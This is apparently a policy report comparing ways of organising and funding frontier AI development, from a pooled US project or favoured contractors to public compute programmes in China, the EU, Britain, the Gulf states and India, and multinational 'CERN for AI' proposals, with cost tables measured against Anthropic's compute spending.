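Under one arrangement, the government would give a few favoured contractors clearances, secure sites and priority for chips, much as it relies on a few manufacturers for fighter jets. The best argument for this is that the state would get strong protection without running the research itself, and could replace a supplier that failed. The Defense Department could stop using Claude partly because it also had contracts with Google, OpenAI and xAI. The June memorandum calls for several suppliers for the same reason.

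Competition would shrink over time, because a company without clearances and secure sites could not easily qualify later. The selected companies and the government would come to depend on each other. A contractor that relied on the government for its chips could hardly refuse a demand like the one Anthropic refused, so it would struggle to enforce its own limits on surveillance or autonomous weapons. Officials could also favour loyal companies over capable ones.

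A single pooled project would end the race between American developers and could take more time to test its models. Its staff would share their results, and it would pay for top-level security once rather than five times. At the hypothetical $1 billion a year, that would save $4 billion annually, a small sum next to the five companies' compute bills. The greater benefit would be fewer people and sites for spies to target. In the best case, Congress would set the project's rules by law and let several independent bodies inspect it.

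A pooled project would also concentrate power most, because no American competitor could offer an alternative, expose a mistake or hire away a researcher who objected. Anthropic's case gives some reason to doubt Aschenbrenner's expectation that the courts would keep such a project in check. The first final ruling took almost six months, the two courts disagreed about why the government had acted, and the appeals court deferred to officials on national security. A pooled project would raise the same questions, with far more secrecy and no private company that could afford to sue.

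Allies would have little assurance of keeping access to a pooled project, even if they helped build it. British scientists worked on the Manhattan Project under a wartime agreement, but in 1946 Congress passed a law that cut Britain off from American nuclear secrets. Britain then built its own bomb and tested it in 1952.

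## What governments outside the United States can pay for

A government that fears losing access to American models can pay for its own computing power. The announced plans are hard to compare because many combine public money with private investment, and some include budgets that no parliament has approved. For scale, a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion, and a year of Anthropic's compute at its third-quarter 2026 rate costs about $40 billion.

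### China

China's central government supports AI mainly by buying shares in companies through investment funds. In January 2025, state investors set up a national AI fund with 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion). That March, officials announced a venture capital fund that was supposed to attract about 1 trillion yuan ($138 billion) over 20 years. When it opened in December, the central government's contribution was 100 billion yuan ($14 billion), and local governments, state companies and private investors are supposed to supply the rest. The fund also invests in other fields, such as quantum technology. A separate fund of 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion), set up in 2024, invests in chipmaking.

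Local governments in China lower the cost of using chips. Shanghai offered companies 600 million yuan of vouchers for computing time in 2025. In November of that year, the Financial Times reported that provinces such as Gansu and Guizhou had cut electricity prices by up to half for data centres with Chinese chips, which need more power than Nvidia's for the same work.

There is no official total for all this support. In June 2025, Bank of America's analysts forecast that AI capital spending in China would be up to $98 billion that year, with about $56 billion from government and $24 billion from large internet companies. The government figure covers far more than frontier training.

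Private companies train China's best-known models. Alibaba promised in February 2025 to spend at least 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, more than the chipmaking fund's capital. Smaller developers have much less to spend. China's six leading AI companies together earn only about 10 per cent of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue, according to Epoch AI. Cheap public compute is therefore worth more to a Chinese start-up than to a leading American developer.

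### The European Union's gigafactories

On 30 July 2026 the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and European governments buy supercomputers, invited bids to build up to seven "AI gigafactories". The European Commission presented this as an investment of more than €30 billion, or about $34.5 billion at the exchange rate in Avcioglu (2026), in *EU launches tender for up to 7 AI gigafactories*. EuroHPC JU's *CfT AIGF Tender Specifications V1* (2026) shows that little of that investment is certain.

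| Part | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU money, first phase | €1 billion | Committed |
| National money, first phase | At least €1 billion | Governments must commit it for each bid |
| EU money, second phase | Up to €4 billion | Depends on the next long-term EU budget, from 2028 |
| National money, second phase | At least as much as the EU pays | Depends on the same budget |
| Private money | More than €20 billion | Expected |

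The EU and national governments will buy computing time for researchers, companies and public bodies to use. They will pay in instalments, over perhaps five years, at a price agreed in advance, while the winning companies pay to build and run the sites. Taxpayers will own no part of the sites, but they will avoid most of the loss if one fails. The promised income should make it easier for the companies to borrow.

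The EU can pay at most 17 per cent of the cost of a site's computing equipment. A large site would need €5.9 billion of equipment to receive the full €1 billion, but the tender gives a minimum cost of €4 billion to €5 billion for a whole site, so some sites may receive less.

Four medium sites must eventually hold at least 75,000 H100-equivalents each, and three large sites at least 100,000 each. Together, the seven sites must hold at least 600,000, about a third of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The first phase requires only 220,000.

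A large site working on nothing else could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about five and a half months, at 35 per cent utilization. But public money will pay for only about a third of the site. If public authorities got a third of the computing time in return, the run would take 16 months, longer than the 8.6 months that Epoch AI considers the longest useful run. Public authorities can ask for the chips in one block for a large training run, but the operator only has to provide them on a "best-efforts basis".

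The programme is also late. The Commission first expected four or five applicants, and 77 projects expressed interest in 2025 (ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026)). But three weeks before the original deadline of 12 November 2026, no one had submitted a bid (Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026)). The deadline for large sites has been extended twice and is now 30 December (El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026)). EuroHPC moved the deadline for medium sites to February 2027 so that governments could finish their budget procedures (EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026)).

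Companies have doubts about the returns too. Deutsche Telekom is considering a bid but is wary of the economics, according to TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance*. If EuroHPC chooses the winners in early 2027 and the sites open within 18 months of signing, the first chips will start running in the second half of 2028.

The sites would give Europe more control over the buildings than over the technology inside them. European staff must run the core systems, but American cloud companies can rent capacity and run their own services on it. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) points out that the chips will still come from the United States. The tender encourages bidders to add European chips in the second phase but does not require them to.

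### The United Kingdom

Britain's Compute Roadmap of July 2025 promised up to £2 billion ($2.7 billion) for public computing by 2030. This includes about £1 billion to expand the AI Research Resource, a group of supercomputers for researchers, and up to £750 million for a national supercomputer in Edinburgh. The government also gave its Sovereign AI Unit up to £500 million to support British AI companies, partly by investing in them.

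The UK plans to make its AI Research Resource 20 times as powerful. The resource's largest machine in 2025, Isambard-AI in Bristol, had 5,448 chips that each match an H100's peak speed, so the target is roughly 110,000 H100-equivalents. That is similar in size to one large European gigafactory, but the machines would be shared among many research projects.

The much larger sums announced for Britain are private money. When Donald Trump visited in September 2025, ministers announced £31 billion ($42 billion) of investment by American technology companies, including £22 billion from Microsoft. The companies decide what to run on the chips they buy. Kalash notes that Britain treats data centres as critical national infrastructure, but this status protects existing sites and does not pay for new ones.

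### The Gulf states

The Gulf states' money for AI comes mostly from sovereign wealth funds, which already hold it as investments. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund has about $900 billion in total assets, and the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority has about $1 trillion. The funds have set aside only a small part of this for AI. MGX, the Abu Dhabi company that helped fund Stargate, aims to manage $100 billion, including money from outside investors.

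Some of this money buys shares in American developers. MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, so Gulf capital already helps pay for frontier training in the United States. Owning these shares does not enable a Gulf state to train a model itself.

The rest pays for clusters at home. In May 2025 the Abu Dhabi company G42 announced a one-gigawatt site for OpenAI, the first part of a planned five-gigawatt campus. Humain, a company owned by the Saudi fund, plans 1.9 gigawatts by 2030, which would cost about $72 billion at the American price. American companies will be major customers of both, so only part of the capacity will be available for a national model.

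The US government decides how fast these sites can fill with chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let G42 and Humain each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. If one GB300 equals two or three H100s, each company could add 70,000 to 105,000 H100-equivalents, only about 4 to 6 per cent of what OpenAI had at the time.

### India and Sarvam AI

In March 2024 India's cabinet approved 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.25 billion) over five years for the IndiaAI Mission. Less than half was for computing power, and the rest was for data, training, start-ups and Indian models.

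The best-known recipient is Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru company that develops models for Indian languages. The government has allocated it 4,096 H100s, according to Hindustan Times' *Should the government own a piece of AI companies?*. Sarvam can use the chips at a discount. The mission pays up to 40 per cent of the cost of computing time for the companies it selects, Raj explains in *What Centre's proposed stake in Sarvam means for India's AI ambitions*.

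In return, the government may receive 1 to 2 per cent of Sarvam through debt that converts into shares, without putting in new cash. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* gives a valuation of $1.5 billion, which would make the stake worth $15 million to $30 million. The subsidy may cost about as much. Renting 4,096 H100s for a year at $2 an hour each costs $72 million, and a 40 per cent subsidy would cover $29 million of that. Taxpayers could therefore recover roughly one year's subsidy, but only if the shares keep their value and someone will buy them.

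With 4,096 H100s, Sarvam could repeat DeepSeek V3's final training run in about four weeks, but a run the size of GPT-4's would take more than five months. In a July 2026 interview with Das (*Sarvam open to govt owning stake in frontier model firms*), Sarvam's co-founder Pratyush Kumar promised a model with a trillion parameters within six months. The model would have more parameters than V3, but its training run would not necessarily cost more.

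Harish Mehta, a founder of the Indian software industry's trade association, told Hindustan Times that India had already lost the race to build large language models. He thinks governments are good at paying for roads and airports, which last. A model, he thinks, needs constant improvement by researchers who can leave. Jaspreet Bindra of the advisory firm AI & Beyond told Raj that a public stake can be justified when access to scarce compute greatly reduces a company's risk, but "it should be the exception, not the model". He would rather build infrastructure that everyone can share.

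Sarvam also plans to run open-weight models for customers, including some from China. Critics question whether a company with subsidized chips should build a business on foreign models. In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan blame government policy more than Sarvam, arguing that India has supported a few companies without building the industry around them.

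### The sums on one scale

The table includes only public money, except that MGX's target also counts outside investors. The Chinese rows may overlap.

| Programme | Amount | Period | Status | One-gigawatt data centres | Weeks of Anthropic's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, national AI fund | $8.2 billion | From 2025 | Established | 0.2 | 11 |
| China, central share of venture fund | $14 billion | 20 years | Committed | 0.4 | 18 |
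| China, all government AI investment | $56 billion | 2025 | Bank's estimate | 1.5 | 73 |
| EU gigafactories, first phase | $2.3 billion | About 5 years | EU half committed | 0.06 | 3 |
| EU gigafactories, both phases | $11.5 billion | Into the 2030s | Mostly uncommitted | 0.3 | 15 |
| UK public computing | $2.7 billion | To 2030 | Planned maximum | 0.07 | 4 |
| Abu Dhabi, MGX | $100 billion | Not fixed | Target | 2.6 | 130 |
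| IndiaAI Mission | $1.25 billion | 5 years from 2024 | Approved | 0.03 | 2 |

Even counting all the private money, the EU's seven gigafactories together would cost less than one typical one-gigawatt site in the United States. The table probably understates what Chinese money buys, since construction and electricity are cheaper in China.

### Who could pay for a run, and who for a lab

Every government in the table could afford to rent chips for one run like Grok 4's, which cost about $490 million. A billion-dollar run would take most of India's mission budget, but less than half of Britain's computing budget or of the first phase of the EU's. A government would also need a team that knew how to train the model, and a supplier willing to free up 100,000 or more chips for months.

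Sustaining a lab that can do such runs takes around $10 billion a year in R&D compute. Matching everything Anthropic spends on compute, including inference for customers, takes four times that. None of the European, British or Indian programmes comes close to either sum. Their governments could find the money if they wanted to, but the choice would be painful:

- **European Union:** $40 billion is about €35 billion, almost a fifth of the EU's annual budget. National governments would have to pay most of it.
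- **United Kingdom:** The same sum is about £30 billion, roughly half of what Britain spends on defence.
- **India:** It would take about 7 per cent of the central government's yearly spending.

China and the richest Gulf states could more easily afford $40 billion a year. That is less than Bank of America's estimate of Chinese government AI investment in 2025, and about 4 per cent of the assets of either large Gulf fund. But if Anthropic's compute spending quadrupled again in a year, a state that had matched it and then held its spending steady would be spending only a quarter as much as Anthropic.

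China's first obstacle would be getting enough advanced chips. It has many researchers and is adding far more generating capacity than the United States, but export controls limit its access to the best chips, and its own factories can't yet supply replacements. More public money would mainly help by expanding those factories, which takes years.

Gulf states have plenty of gas and solar power, but they need American licences to import chips, and much of their expertise comes from abroad. A Gulf government could hire a research team more easily than it could guarantee the team a supply of chips, because a later US president could tighten the licences.

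The EU and Britain can buy Nvidia's chips, but electricity is expensive and new grid connections are slow. An AI gigafactory needs more than 120 megawatts, and getting that much from the grid is one of the main challenges for Italy's bid to host one, according to Key4biz's *Gigafactory AI, più che le città si candidano le partecipate di Stato*. A one-gigawatt site would need about eight times as much. Staff are a smaller problem in Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, but a public lab would have to compete with Google's salaries.

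India's first constraint would be money. Even with enough money, it would depend on imported chips and have to persuade experienced researchers to stay. India and the smaller European countries can afford to train models that are a year or two behind the frontier, which takes far less compute.

### Proposals to pool the money

If no single European government will pay for a leading lab, several countries could share the cost. Supporters often call this a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments founded in 1954. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, used the comparison when she announced the gigafactories in February 2025. But the gigafactories are commercial data centres with many customers, rather than one laboratory with a common research programme like CERN.

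CERN's budget is roughly 1.4 billion Swiss francs a year, which would pay for about two weeks of Anthropic's compute. Advocates of a version for AI want much more:

| Proposal | Budget | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank | €30–35 billion over the first three years | $12–13 billion |
| CAIRNE, a network of European AI researchers | €100 billion over six years | $19 billion |

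At today's prices, either budget would cover the R&D compute of a lab that does billion-dollar training runs. CAIRNE's would equal about half of Anthropic's current compute spending. A larger group of countries could easily afford the cost. The EU, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea together produce about $30 trillion a year, so $40 billion would be 0.13 per cent of their output. The United States spent three times that share of its output on the Manhattan Project at the project's peak.

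Besides avoiding duplicate experiments, pooling would give members a model that the US government could not withdraw. Pooling could also be used to end the race to develop the most advanced AI. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop such AI. This would require the United States and China to stop their own companies from developing it. A European laboratory would not need their agreement, but it would add another competitor to the race.

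The most serious practical objection to a joint laboratory is that it would take too long to set up. CERN's members approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and it started up in 2008. A chip loses about half its value in two years, so if governments took even five years to agree on a site and a budget, they would be planning around obsolete equipment. The gigafactories are already behind schedule, although they need no new treaty. A smaller group could start sooner by renting chips, but its members would still have to approve more money to keep up whenever frontier models advanced.

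National interests could also make the money less effective. Governments that contribute usually want jobs and contracts in return, which encourages projects to spread their sites across countries. The Telia and Nokia consortium, for example, wants to divide a gigafactory between Finland, Sweden, Estonia and Latvia. The EU's tender limits this by requiring at least 75,000 H100-equivalents in one place.

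CERN is a poor example to follow on security. It publishes its research and welcomes scientists from many countries, whereas a frontier lab has to keep its weights and methods secret. Every new member country would bring more staff to vet and another government that spies could target. A project that published its weights would avoid much of this problem but would also give its results to rivals who had paid nothing.

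Members would also have to agree on who could use the model for military purposes and who could stop a dangerous training run. Equal votes would protect small countries but might discourage the largest contributors. In 2025 researchers at Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, suggested learning from Intelsat, the international satellite organisation founded in 1964. Its members' votes depended on their investment, and the United States began with 61 per cent of the votes. A similar rule might persuade the United States to join an AI project, but the other members would again depend on American decisions.

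The country that hosted the cluster would have power over it regardless of the voting rules, because it could seize the chips or cut off their electricity. Dividing the chips among several members would reduce this risk but slow large training runs.
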